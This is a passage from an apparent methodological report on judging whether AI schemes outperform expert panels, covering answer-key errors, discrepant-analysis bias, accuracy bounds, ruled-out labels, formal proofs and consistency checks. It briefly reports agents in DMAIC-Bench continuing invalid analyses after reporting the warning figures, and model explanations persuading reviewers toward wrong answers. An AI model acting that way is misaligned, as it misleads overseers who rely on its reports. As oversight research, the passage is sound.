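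The 93.1% is less trustworthy if the adjudicators examined only the data points on which otto-SR and the published review differed, because any mistake the two shared would still count as correct. Shared mistakes could hardly explain the whole 13.4-point lead over the human researchers, since at least 300 or so of the 4,495 labels would have to be wrong, nearly all in otto-SR's favour. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a rival system, cautions that otto-SR's evaluation used a language model as the judge. Such a judge can misread a correct answer even when the label is right.

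The screening test had no adjudicated labels and used the original reviewers' decisions about which studies to include as its reference. Against those decisions, otto-SR's specificity was 97.9%. In a later phase, otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews, and people checked all the discrepancies. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original searches. But if the reviewers in the screening test had also overlooked eligible studies, any that otto-SR correctly included would have counted as false positives and lowered its measured specificity.

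Cao, who leads the project, calls the performance superhuman in a 2026 conference abstract with the same title. But the human researchers in the comparison did not write the published reviews, so the 13.4-point lead does not show that otto-SR beats the original experts. The study also did not compare otto-SR with the same models doing the whole job from a single instruction, a comparison needed to test decomposition. According to the UBC Wiki, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction. Newer models might well be right more often when they disagree with a published review.

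### Errors in an expert-written mathematics test

Mathematics problems are meant to have one answer, unlike clinical data, which leave some room for interpretation. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced that more than 60 mathematicians had helped develop it and that other experts had reviewed each problem. Second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

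In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Most of the flags looked valid, and a full human review was to follow. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

Bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the gap between 42% and one in 20, because even a random sample of 25 problems would almost never contain only one or two faulty ones if 42% were faulty. The collection grew after the 2024 announcement, and the later problems may have been worse. The 2026 review may have counted faults that the earlier reviewers let pass. Experts who check a colleague's problem may also overlook faults they would notice if they had to solve it from scratch.

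Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models' scores rose across the board after the corrections, while their rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. We should expect a general rise when wrong answers in the key are corrected. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of guessing one at less than 1%. When the key is wrong, a model therefore loses marks for correct answers and almost never gains any for incorrect ones, unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. If all 147 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored at most 58% on the old version.

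FrontierMath is a useful warning for anyone planning a decomposition experiment, although it isn't one either, because it had conditions that most panels lack. Specialists wrote the questions, experts reviewed every one, and the questions were chosen to have answers that a computer can check.

### Wrong keys and faulty questions

The 42% includes both wrong keys and faulty questions. When the key is wrong, the question has a true answer that differs from the key's, and researchers can correct the key and re-mark the answers they already have. A faulty question may have several defensible answers or none, so no answer to it counts as a correct answer marked wrong. If researchers rewrite the question, the scheme has to answer it again.

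According to systems-analysis.ru, the new version changed problem statements as well as how answers are evaluated. Epoch AI's changelog gives one count for both kinds of change. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from changes to questions that models could not have answered as originally written.

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. One question asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the dataset has no figure. OpenAI's GPT-5 replied that the figure was missing and asked for it. This was the best available response, but the automated judge marked it wrong because the answer key gave 23.

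Another problem asks for every pair of positive whole numbers $(m, n)$ such that $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists four pairs, built from 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5 gave a general condition, $m^2+n^2 = 5(mn-1)$, which covers those four and many more. The pair (9, 2) shows that the key is incomplete, because $9^2+2^2 = 85$ is five times $9 \times 2 - 1 = 17$. One automated judge, instructed to treat the key as correct, marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

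Ballon and colleagues found this case while checking 100 of GPT-5's answers on which two automated judges had disagreed. The answer key was wrong or incomplete for 11 of the 100, and the question was ill-posed for three. Because the sample contains only disputed answers, these figures are not error rates for the whole set. A mathematician had already checked twice that every problem could be solved, but the three ambiguities only became clear when somebody tried to solve the problems. The second reviewers of FrontierMath may have missed errors for the same reason.

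Most of the other disputes had nothing to do with the keys and usually arose because one judge failed to see that two expressions were equal, for instance when GPT-5 simplified a long sum to $\lceil n(n+1)/3 \rceil$ and the key left it as a sum. A correct answer can therefore be marked wrong because of the key, the question or the judge, and researchers who want to know how good their panel is have to count these causes separately.

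Definitions matter for simpler questions too. *EviStreams* (2026), a tool for extracting data from medical papers, lets experts define what each field should contain. In tests on four collections of papers, those definitions affected the quality of the extracted data far more than the choice of language model did. Some of the 38 changed labels in the rheumatology study may likewise come from an unclear definition of "drug" rather than careless reading.

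### The bias in reviewing only disagreements

Correcting the panel's labels only on items where the scheme and the panel disagree can raise the scheme's score above its true accuracy. In the example with 1,000 items, suppose a flawless reviewer examines the 100 disagreements, finds that the scheme was right on 50, and corrects those labels. The scheme's score rises from 90% to 95%, but its true accuracy is still 90%.

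The review raised the share of correct labels from 90% to 95%, but it removed only the misreadings that lowered the scheme's measured accuracy. It left the 50 items that the scheme and the panel both got wrong, because nobody disagreed about them.

Flipping a coin for each of the 100 disagreements, instead of using the reviewer, would also have raised the score to about 95%, because about 50 of them would have gone in the scheme's favor. This kind of review can never lower a score, however badly the reviewer does it, because it excludes the items already counted as correct.

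Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades under the name discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. It arises when a new test may be more sensitive than the old one, because infected people whom only the new test detects look like false positives. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* describes how researchers retest the apparent false positives, reclassify those with a confirmed infection, and recalculate the new test's results. Critics object that the retesting is selective.

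The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, tells manufacturers not to use results revised in this way. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 people. The new test and the old test agree on 211 of them (95.9%). A definitive test of the other nine agrees with the new test in eight cases and with the old test in one. If the researchers revise their table accordingly, agreement rises to 219 out of 220 (99.5%).

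The example also includes the definitive result for everyone else, which a real study of this kind would not have. Both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed. The new test was right about 212 people, or 96.4%, so the original figure was closer to the truth than the revised one. The distortion is worse among ill people alone. The revised table implies that the new test detects 45 of 46 of them (98%), but it actually detects 44 of 51 (86%).

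Statisticians have debated whether the bias from selective review is worse than the one it removes. The four groups give a simple answer for accuracy. Let $s$ be the share of items on which only the scheme is right, and $b$ the share on which the scheme and the panel give the same wrong answer. Then

$$m_{\text{before}} = a - s + b, \qquad m_{\text{after}} = a + b.$$

The score is off by the difference between $s$ and $b$ before a perfect review and too high by $b$ after it, so the review brings the score closer to true accuracy only if $s$ is more than twice $b$. The first two rows below use the 1,000 items, and the last two use the outdated-textbook version of the running example, scored against one expert's labels.

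| Example | True accuracy | Score before review | Score after a perfect review of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% scheme and panel, wrong together on 50 of 1,000 items | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% scheme and panel, independent errors | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| FDA's two tests | 96.4% | 95.9% | 99.5% |
| Perfect scheme, 200 claims | 100% | 78.5% | 100% |
| Scheme built from the same textbook, 200 claims | 90% | 88.5% | 100% |

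Reviewing disagreements works well when errors are independent. It also stops the scheme built from the outdated textbook from scoring higher than the perfect scheme. But both then score 100%, so an experimenter would have no reason to prefer the perfect one.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a survey of methods, notes that researchers are usually advised against discrepant analysis, which uses a further test to settle only the cases where two tests conflict. Practice still varies. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compares a new test for respiratory infections with an established one. The two tests gave 86 conflicting results, and a third test agreed with the new one in 55 of those cases. The researchers reported this but did not reclassify any results, because the third test was also fallible and they had used it only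 on the disputed samples. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, the researchers also retested only the samples with conflicting results, but they took the majority result of the three tests as correct and scored the new test against it.

The rheumatology study followed the second pattern, so its revised labels overstate the accuracy of both the humans and the models on any abstract they all got wrong. The FrontierMath review was broader because its AI-assisted check covered every problem, not only those a particular model had failed. Even so, an AI reviewer that made the same mistake as a problem's author would not have flagged it.

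### When the reviewer reads the model's reasons

A model's reasons can help the reviewer notice a line in the abstract or a pair of numbers that the panel missed, but they can also lead the reviewer to believe something false.

In the example with 1,000 items, 50 of the 100 disagreements are the scheme's mistakes. If its reasons persuade the reviewer in ten of those cases, the reviewer replaces ten correct labels with wrong ones, and the scheme's score after review is 96% instead of 95%. If its reasons always persuade the reviewer, the score is 100% because the labels are now the scheme's own answers, 10% of which are wrong.

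Comments changed some experts' minds in Cecil and Freedman's study, and the fourth reviewer in the rheumatology study also read the models' explanations. Ballon and colleagues' mathematicians settled hard cases with help from a group of AI models that included GPT-5, whose answers were in dispute. These influences hardly matter for a claim like the one about (9, 2), because anyone can do the sum, but they matter more for a question such as whether a trial of a special diet with vitamin supplements counts as a drug trial.

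The fourth reviewer kept 50 of the 88 drug labels and 27 of the 45 patient numbers, even though at least four models disagreed with the label in each case and the reviewer could see their explanations. If those decisions were right, a researcher who assumed that the models were right and the human labels wrong in these cases would have been mistaken more often than not. The counts show that the reviewer did not always defer to the models, but they do not prove that the reviewer was careful, since coin flips would have kept, on average, 44 drug labels and 22 or 23 patient numbers.

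Hiding the source of each answer keeps adjudicators' general trust or distrust of machines from affecting their judgments. Both the otto-SR study and *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025), which compared reviewers with and without AI help, used blinded adjudication. But blinding can't protect an adjudicator from a good argument for a wrong answer. The adjudicator also needs the best case for the existing label, which panels that vote or fill in forms seldom write down.

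### Whether separate steps make appeals more reliable

If a scheme's answer comes with its steps, the reviewer can look for the disputed step and check it. Suppose the label is 139 patients and the scheme's answer is 149, with three groups of 48, 51 and 50 listed. The reviewer can find each number in the abstract and add them up, and this check doesn't depend on how persuasively the model writes.

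Some evidence suggests that dividing the work among several AI agents can make answers easier to trace. *ReviewPilot* (2026) uses this approach to extract data from papers. Between 70% and 71% of its answers both matched the reference set and came with at least one excerpt that appeared in the source paper, compared with 53% to 56% for a single prompt. Accuracy alone improved much less, by 1.5 to 1.7 F1 points. But AgentSLR, another agent-based system, reached only 41% to 45%, so using agents does not guarantee more traceable answers. *ReviewPilot* also notes that a genuine excerpt can fail to support the answer. These figures measure how often a reviewer would have something to check, not whether the reviewer would decide correctly.

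If every step must pass for an appeal to succeed, one mistaken check is enough to reject a correct answer, as with five-part claims. Suppose every answer under appeal has five steps, a wrong answer has exactly one false step, and the reviewer accepts a true step 95% of the time and catches a false one 90% of the time. About 39 of the 50 correct answers in the example would win their appeals, compared with about four of the 50 wrong ones.

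The steps of an analysis can also each be correct without supporting its conclusion. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI agents industrial data to analyse in stages. At some stages, the right move was to stop, for example because the measuring instrument had turned out to be unreliable. In 272 of these cases, the agent reported the warning figure correctly, but in 201 of them it went ahead with the invalid analysis anyway. A reviewer who checked only the calculations could have approved every one and still accepted an invalid result.

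Labels for steps can be wrong too. An expert review of a sample of decisions from DMAIC-Bench led the researchers to accept a valid alternative statistical test in the automatic scoring. Peng and colleagues also point out that their automatic checks would not detect a rule misapplied in both the tasks and the scoring program, so they had experts confirm the labels as well.

Evidence from oversight experiments is mixed. The sub-questions in Recchia and colleagues' study did not help people judge GPT-4's answers, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics mostly helped judges who tested the objections themselves. Neither study tested appeals against a label. In a direct test, reviewers would see the same disputed answers either whole or in steps. Some answers would be wrong but persuasive, and the researchers would need another source for the correct answers.

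Formal proofs are the extreme case of answers whose steps can be checked one at a time. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer checks each step, and a proof that passes is correct even if it looks strange to experts. Experts can then dispute only whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. Epoch AI has assembled 68 open problems in this form. Fifty of the statements came from an existing Google project, and AI translated the other 18 into Lean. Epoch AI warns that those statements may still contain errors, so a model could correctly prove a statement that differs from the original problem.

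## Ways to show that a scheme is more accurate than the panel

A panel always gets 100% when scored against its own labels, so no score against those labels can show that a scheme is more accurate than the panel. The experimenter needs other evidence about the true answers, or at least an assumption about how the scheme and the panel make errors.

### A blinded review of matches and mismatches

Suppose a scheme and a panel each answer 200 questions that have several possible answers, and agree on 160. Reviewers who are better informed than the panel, perhaps because they have the source documents or much more time, judge all 40 mismatches and find that the scheme was right on 22, the panel on 15 and neither on 3. They also judge a random 40 of the 160 matches and find the shared answer right on 38, or 95%, which suggests that about 152 of the 160 shared answers are right.

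| | Items | Scheme right | Panel right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches (estimated from the sample) | 160 | 152 | 152 |
| Mismatches | 40 | 22 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 174 (87%) | 167 (83.5%) |

When the scheme and the panel give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so those items add equally to both totals. Any difference in accuracy must come from the items where they disagree. The scheme leads by seven items, or 3.5 percentage points, however many of the shared answers are wrong.

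The scheme's own accuracy also depends on the matches. From the mismatches alone, it could be between 11% and 91%. An experimenter who reviewed only the mismatches and assumed that every match was right would report 91%, which is biased upward. Based on the sample of 40 matches, between 2 and 24 of all 160 are wrong, with 95% confidence. This puts the scheme's accuracy between 79% and 90% and the panel's between 75.5% and 86.5%.

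The reviewers should not know which answer came from the scheme, or whether the scheme and the panel agreed. The experimenter can mix the 80 items together, have the reviewers answer each question from the evidence, and only then compare their answers with those of the scheme and the panel. This also protects the reviewers from a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer. It takes longer than choosing between two answers, but the experimenter pays for 80 careful reviews instead of 200.

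### Whether 22 against 15 is convincing

The scheme's seven-item lead could be luck. If the scheme and the panel were equally accurate on questions of this kind, each of the 37 mismatches that one of them got right would be like a coin toss, and a split of 22 to 15 or wider, in either direction, would happen 32% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 2.4 points in the panel's favour to 9.4 in the scheme's.

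With 37 such items, the split would have to be at least 25 to 12 to pass the usual 5% test. If the true proportions are those found here, an experimenter would need about 1,200 questions for an 80% chance of passing. Only the mismatches, about 240 of those questions, would need reviewing for this comparison.

Reviewers' mistakes matter as well, since each wrong verdict changes the lead by two. If the reviewers wrongly favoured the scheme on just four mismatches, the correct count would be 18 to 19. Reviewers who learned from the same outdated textbook as the panel would make the opposite mistake and side with the panel when the scheme was right.

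A blinded review suits questions on which reviewers can be better informed than the panel, such as whether a long report contains an admission or how many patients a trial enrolled. It helps little with a forecast about 2035 or a research question at the edge of a field, because the best available experts may already be on the panel, and equally informed reviewers would only add more votes.

### Agreement with the panel as a lower bound

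Xu and colleagues, whose upper bound on the average expert's accuracy appeared earlier, also prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy that needs no true answers. Their second theorem shows that the rate at which a model matches the panel's combined label cannot exceed its true accuracy, provided that one condition holds. When the panel's label is wrong, the model must give the true answer at least as often as it repeats the panel's mistake. (They state the condition for every possible wrong answer, but the proof uses it only for the one the panel gave.)

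The proof separates the items by whether the panel's label is right. On items where it is right, matching the label is the same as giving the true answer. On the other items, by the condition, the model repeats the panel's mistake no more often than it gives the true answer. Across all items, the model's true accuracy is therefore at least as high as its match rate.

The earlier formula $m = a - s + b$ gives the same result, where $s$ is the share of items on which only the scheme is right and $b$ is the share on which it repeats the panel's mistake. So the match rate $m$ is no higher than the accuracy $a$ exactly when $s \ge b$. In the reviewed example, $s$ is 11% and $b$ is about 4%, so the match rate of 80% is below the estimated accuracy of 87%. Even there, the condition isn't certain to hold, because the scheme alone was right on 22 items and the interval for shared mistakes extends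 to 24.

Xu and colleagues call the condition mild because random guessing satisfies it, since a guesser picks the true answer as often as any particular wrong one. They also tested it on images of coloured shapes. When the combined human answer about the most common shape was wrong, a weaker program gave the true answer 57.9% of the time and a stronger one 89.5%. For colour, both were right every time. But these programs learned from other computer-generated images, apparently without human labels. A scheme tuned on a panel's labels is much more likely to repeat the panel's mistakes.

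### Testing whether a scheme beats the average expert

A scheme must be more accurate than the average expert if the lower bound on its accuracy is above the upper bound on the average expert's accuracy. Suppose pairs of experts agree on 70% of items and a scheme matches the panel's combined label on 86%. Whether the scheme passes this test depends on which upper bound the experimenter uses for the average expert.

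| Upper bound at 70% agreement | Value | Is .86 higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict version, three experts | .894 | No |
| Strict version, eight experts | .859 | Yes, barely |
| Simple counting, (1 + *A*)/2 | .850 | Yes |
| Approximate version, √.70 | .837 | Yes |

With three experts, the scheme passes the approximate version and fails the strict one. The approximate version can be wrong when experts differ in accuracy, so passing it alone would prove little. The counting bound gives stronger evidence because it holds for any panel, and .86 exceeds it, though by only one point.

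All of this treats .70 and .86 as exact, whereas an experimenter with 200 items has only estimates. The match rate may be too high by luck, and the observed agreement may be too low. Xu and colleagues allow a margin $t_l$ for the first error and $t_u$ for the second. If $U$ is the upper bound, the scheme passes with these margins when

$$m - t_l \ge \sqrt{U^2 + t_u},$$

and the confidence in the result is at least

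$$1 - e^{-2Nt_u^2} - e^{-2Nt_l^2}.$$

For the approximate version, $U$ is .837 and the gap to .86 is .023. Their simpler recipe sets $t_u$ to half the gap, about .012, which leaves about .016 for $t_l$. With $N$ = 200, the two exponential terms are .947 and .898, so the confidence is about −.85. Dividing the gap in any other way also gives a negative confidence, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

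At the same rates, 95% confidence would take about 8,500 items. The formula is conservative because it makes no assumption about how the answers vary, and a rougher calculation with ordinary standard errors gives about 800. On 200 items, the scheme would have to match the panel on 198 to reach 95% confidence against the approximate bound. Even matching on all 200 would not reach 95% confidence against the strict bound for three experts.

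Large datasets make the test practical. Xu and colleagues applied it to SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, which has 10,000 test items and an approximate bound of 87.9%. The model SemBERT matched the human labels on 91.9% of items, which gave a confidence of 99.99%. On the two-class version of SST, the sentiment dataset, StructBERT beat the bound by a similar margin (97.1% against 93.9%), but the confidence was only 62% because there were just 1,821 sentences. On the five-class version, no model beat the bound of 66.0%, and the best matched 59.1% of labels.

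A scheme can be more accurate than the average expert but less accurate than the panel. If experts agree on 70% of yes-or-no items and err independently, each is about 82% accurate, but a majority of three is about 91% accurate. A scheme with a true accuracy of 86% would fall between the two. The match rate can't show whether the scheme or the panel is more accurate, because it is the same whichever one is used as the answer key. Under the mirror image of the condition, .86 is therefore a lower bound on the panel's accuracy too.

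The condition fails completely when a scheme copies the majority's labels. In the version of the running example where experts guess on 80 hard claims, each expert and the majority vote are 80% accurate. A scheme that copies the majority is also 80% accurate, but its match rate is 100%, far above the bound of .894. On 1,000 such claims, the formula would give more than 99% confidence that the scheme beats the average expert, even though the two are equally accurate.

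A scheme can violate the condition without access to the panel's labels. The scheme built from the outdated textbook has a true accuracy of 90%. The majority of the three experts is wrong on about 28 claims, and the scheme repeats 20 of those mistakes and gets the other eight right. It therefore matches the panel on 96% of claims, which makes the supposed lower bound six points too high.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions can fail, for example if annotators collude. The models that passed on SNLI and SST may have a milder form of this problem, because they learned from human labels and may have picked up the annotators' habits. The test works best for schemes developed without the panel's answers, on questions with a fixed set of options and several independent labels each.

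### Labels that rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no expert can answer them, but each expert can rule out some answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgments.

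Each question has $K$ options, each with its own specialist. For each question, the experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. The reply either identifies the true answer or rules out one wrong option, which is equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ wrong ones because the specialist was chosen at random.

A system that gives the true answer never picks the ruled-out option. One that gives a wrong answer picks it with probability $1/(K-1)$. If $\hat q$ is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, the estimate of its accuracy is

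$$\hat a = (K-1)\,\hat q - (K-2).$$

For example, a system that picks the ruled-out option on 15 of 300 four-option questions has $\hat q$ = .95 and an estimated accuracy of 3 × .95 − 2 = 85%. On average the estimate is correct, but it is noisier than one from true answers. Its variance with $n$ ruled-out labels is

$$\frac{(a+K-2)(1-a)}{n},$$

which gives a standard error of 3.8 points here, compared with 2.1 for 300 true answers. To match the precision of one true answer, the experimenter needs $1+(K-2)/a$ ruled-out labels. That is 3.4 in this example, but 71 for a system that is 20% accurate on questions with 16 options.

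Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on existing question sets by comparing estimates from samples with the accuracy calculated from every true answer. They also combined the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one. The table shows averages over three runs, with the typical standard deviation within a run in brackets. Most samples contained 300 labels of each kind, but those for GPQA had 120. The combined estimates used $K-1$ ruled-out labels for each true answer.

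| Question set | Accuracy on all true answers | Sample of true answers | Same number of ruled-out labels | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) | 78.0% (1.8) |
| MedQA | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) | 91.9% (1.1) |
| GPQA | 59.5% | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) | 65.1% (3.3) |
| MATH | 44.2% | 47.6% (2.9) | 48.4% (7.7) | 44.9% (2.4) |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 84.9% (2.1) | 80.4% (5.0) | 83.9% (1.6) |

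The combined estimates varied the least and were usually close to the full result, except on GPQA. On 496 Japanese financial reports, where the task was to pick the company's industry from 16 options, ruled-out labels alone gave an estimated accuracy of 11% with a standard deviation of 16 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. With 3,269 reports, the standard deviation fell to six points.

Yin and colleagues generated the labels in these tests from the known answers instead of collecting them from specialists, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how well real specialists would do. Specialists' errors could matter a lot, because the formula multiplies the effect of every wrongly ruled-out answer by $K-1$. If specialists on four-option questions fail to recognise 10% of the cases in their own field and otherwise make no mistakes, about 3% of the "no" labels rule out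 the true answer, and a perfect system's estimated accuracy is only 90%.

An experimenter could compare a scheme with a panel by scoring both against the same ruled-out labels, as long as the specialists were not on the panel. The method suits questions that divide clearly among fields. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing a software fault, where each engineer may be able to say only that the fault is not in their own component. The method doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, because ruling out one answer gives the other. It also estimates accuracy over a set of questions and cannot confirm any particular answer that the specialists have not ruled out.

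### Outcomes that arrive later

When the task is to forecast definite events, the outcome eventually provides a reference label that no expert chose. The experimenter records the scheme's and the panel's forecasts and later scores both against what happened. Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

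One outcome is weak evidence about a probability, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Suppose every event in a set has a 50% chance, and the scheme always forecasts 50% while the panel always forecasts 60%. Their expected Brier scores are .25 and .26. The difference on a single event has a standard deviation of .10, so it takes about 400 independent events for the average difference of .01 to reach twice its standard error. A test with 50 events would probably fail to show that the scheme is more accurate, even though the panel is ten points off on every event.

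Experimenters can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about past events, but a model may remember the result. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out that such a test is hard to run fairly when nobody knows what the model's training data contained. Somebody also has to establish what happened. Paleka and colleagues generated questions from news articles and used an AI service with web access to find the outcomes, and their checks put its error rate below 5%. That is probably lower than the error rate of many panels, but it still limits $r$.

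Some outcomes never appear because people act on the prediction. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the suspect is in jail. If a doctor heeds a warning and operates, the patient may recover, which makes the warning look mistaken. Checking predictions against later outcomes works best for events that the prediction does not influence and that happen before the experiment ends. Accuracy on those events is only indirect evidence of accuracy about 2035.

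### Physical measurements

An experimenter can score both the scheme and the panel against measurements that don't depend on reviewers' opinions, if those measurements cover every item or a random sample. For example, a laboratory can time how long a kettle takes to boil and check whether it leaks. In the skin-lesion study, examining tissue under a microscope revealed diagnoses that experienced dermatologists had got wrong.

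*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) gives some idea of how well language models judge answers without seeing the correct ones. The study concerned solar cells made from perovskite, a type of crystal. The researchers calculated the correct answers from 45,441 experimental records and used them to grade 4,530 answers written by AI systems. When language models judged the answers without seeing the correct ones, the strongest judge's agreement with those grades fell to a kappa of .557, and giving it passages of evidence raised this only to .576. It accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries. Smaller judges ranked systems that invented figures from memory above the rest.

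The figures show that a plausible answer with a precise number in it can be hard to reject without the measurement. The judges were language models, so a human panel might have done better or worse.

Instruments have errors too, and a database may contain mistyped or unrepresentative results. The larger limitation is that measurements can settle only questions about what was measured. Laboratory tests can settle whether the kettle leaks but not whether it deserves four stars, and solar-cell records can show which material performed best but not why. In a decomposition scheme, measurements will often be available for some sub-questions but not for the final answer.

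### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, an experimenter can use questions that no expert has answered and still know when a scheme is right. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 open conjectures that Epoch AI assembled in the proof language Lean, each from a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. To solve one, an AI model must write a formal proof of the conjecture or its negation. A program then checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement, without extra assumptions.

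Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled five in total.

One of the first two concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether a graph can need infinitely many colours to give joined points different colours, even though every finite piece of it is very close to needing only two. They suspected that such graphs exist however strictly one defines "close". GPT-6 Astra proved that if the definition is strict enough, three colours always suffice. If the experimenters had used the three mathematicians' opinion as the reference label, they would have marked a correct answer wrong.

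Expert refereeing is the alternative for proofs in ordinary language. For contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from AI systems, with two or three referees for each. The referees could weigh novelty and clarity and ask for minor corrections, which Lean cannot do. But their verdicts were subjective, and the organisers would need to repeat the refereeing for every new system.

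Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, checked that each of the 18 AI-translated statements matched the original problem. But some questions have no single translation. In an earlier project, an AI system worked on an Erdős problem about the density of a set of numbers, and "density" has several technical meanings. The system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another. The question is still open for a third.

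Failure to find a proof is also hard to interpret. A model may have the right argument but be unable to write it in Lean, perhaps because the argument relies on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. The two successes prove that the model can answer two questions that experts had failed to answer, but measuring its accuracy would also require knowing how often it is wrong when it answers without a proof. Few questions outside mathematics and some parts of software can be stated in a form that allows a formal proof.

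### Logical consistency checks

An experimenter without outcomes, measurements or proofs can still check whether a scheme's answers are consistent with each other. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team has to survive the group stage to win the tournament. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

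For yes-or-no answers, a scheme's contradictions limit its accuracy in the same way as disagreement between experts does. Suppose a scheme judges 200 claims and, separately, the opposite of each. If it contradicts itself on 40 of the claims, at least 40 of its 400 answers are wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. This is the (1 + *A*)/2 limit, where *A* is now the share of claims on which the scheme's two answers are consistent.

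If a scheme never contradicts itself, the limit on its accuracy is 100%, which excludes nothing. The scheme built from the outdated textbook could pass every check while getting 10% of the claims wrong. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies tests from economics to language models, also says that passing shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are right. A model could also pass by following a fixed rule of thumb.

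Inconsistency doesn't show that a scheme is worse than the panel either. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. They compared its evaluations of positions before and after rotating or reflecting the board in ways that don't affect the game. The evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and in 0.6% of 200,000 artificial positions they changed by more than 0.25. In one real game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at zero once Black had played it. A novice can see that one of those numbers must be badly wrong, despite being much worse at chess than the program.

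Consistency may partly indicate accuracy when an experimenter compares many schemes. Paleka and colleagues measured how badly a range of language-model forecasters violated ten logical rules, then compared the violations with the forecasters' Brier scores once the outcomes were known. A correlation near 1 means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Rule | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
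|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) must equal P(A and B) | .92 | .71 |
| P(A and B) must fit P(A) and P(B) | .68 | .54 |
| P(A) and P(not A) must add to 1 | .60 | −.36 |
| P(A or B) must fit P(A) and P(B) | .14 | −.24 |

Consistency on the first rule correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions, but results for the other rules were mixed, and the correlation for the simplest rule was in the wrong direction on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and they attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster that always predicts 50% would satisfy seven of the ten rules, though not the first one in the table.

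The relationship between consistency and accuracy also weakens when developers aim for consistency directly. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey a rule, the forecasts violated that rule less but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a model to forecast reduced violations of the rule for "A and B" by 75% on one measure but made its forecasts for an event and its opposite less consistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) imposes consistency on related forecasts, with the aim of not making them less accurate. A scheme treated this way would pass the consistency checks by construction, so passing would not be evidence of accuracy.

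Consistency checks are one of the few tests available now for questions about 2035. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 of them for events that resolve by 2028. The checks are most useful for finding errors. An experimenter can run the same checks on the scheme and the panel and send each set of contradictory answers to reviewers, who then know that at least one answer in the set is wrong.
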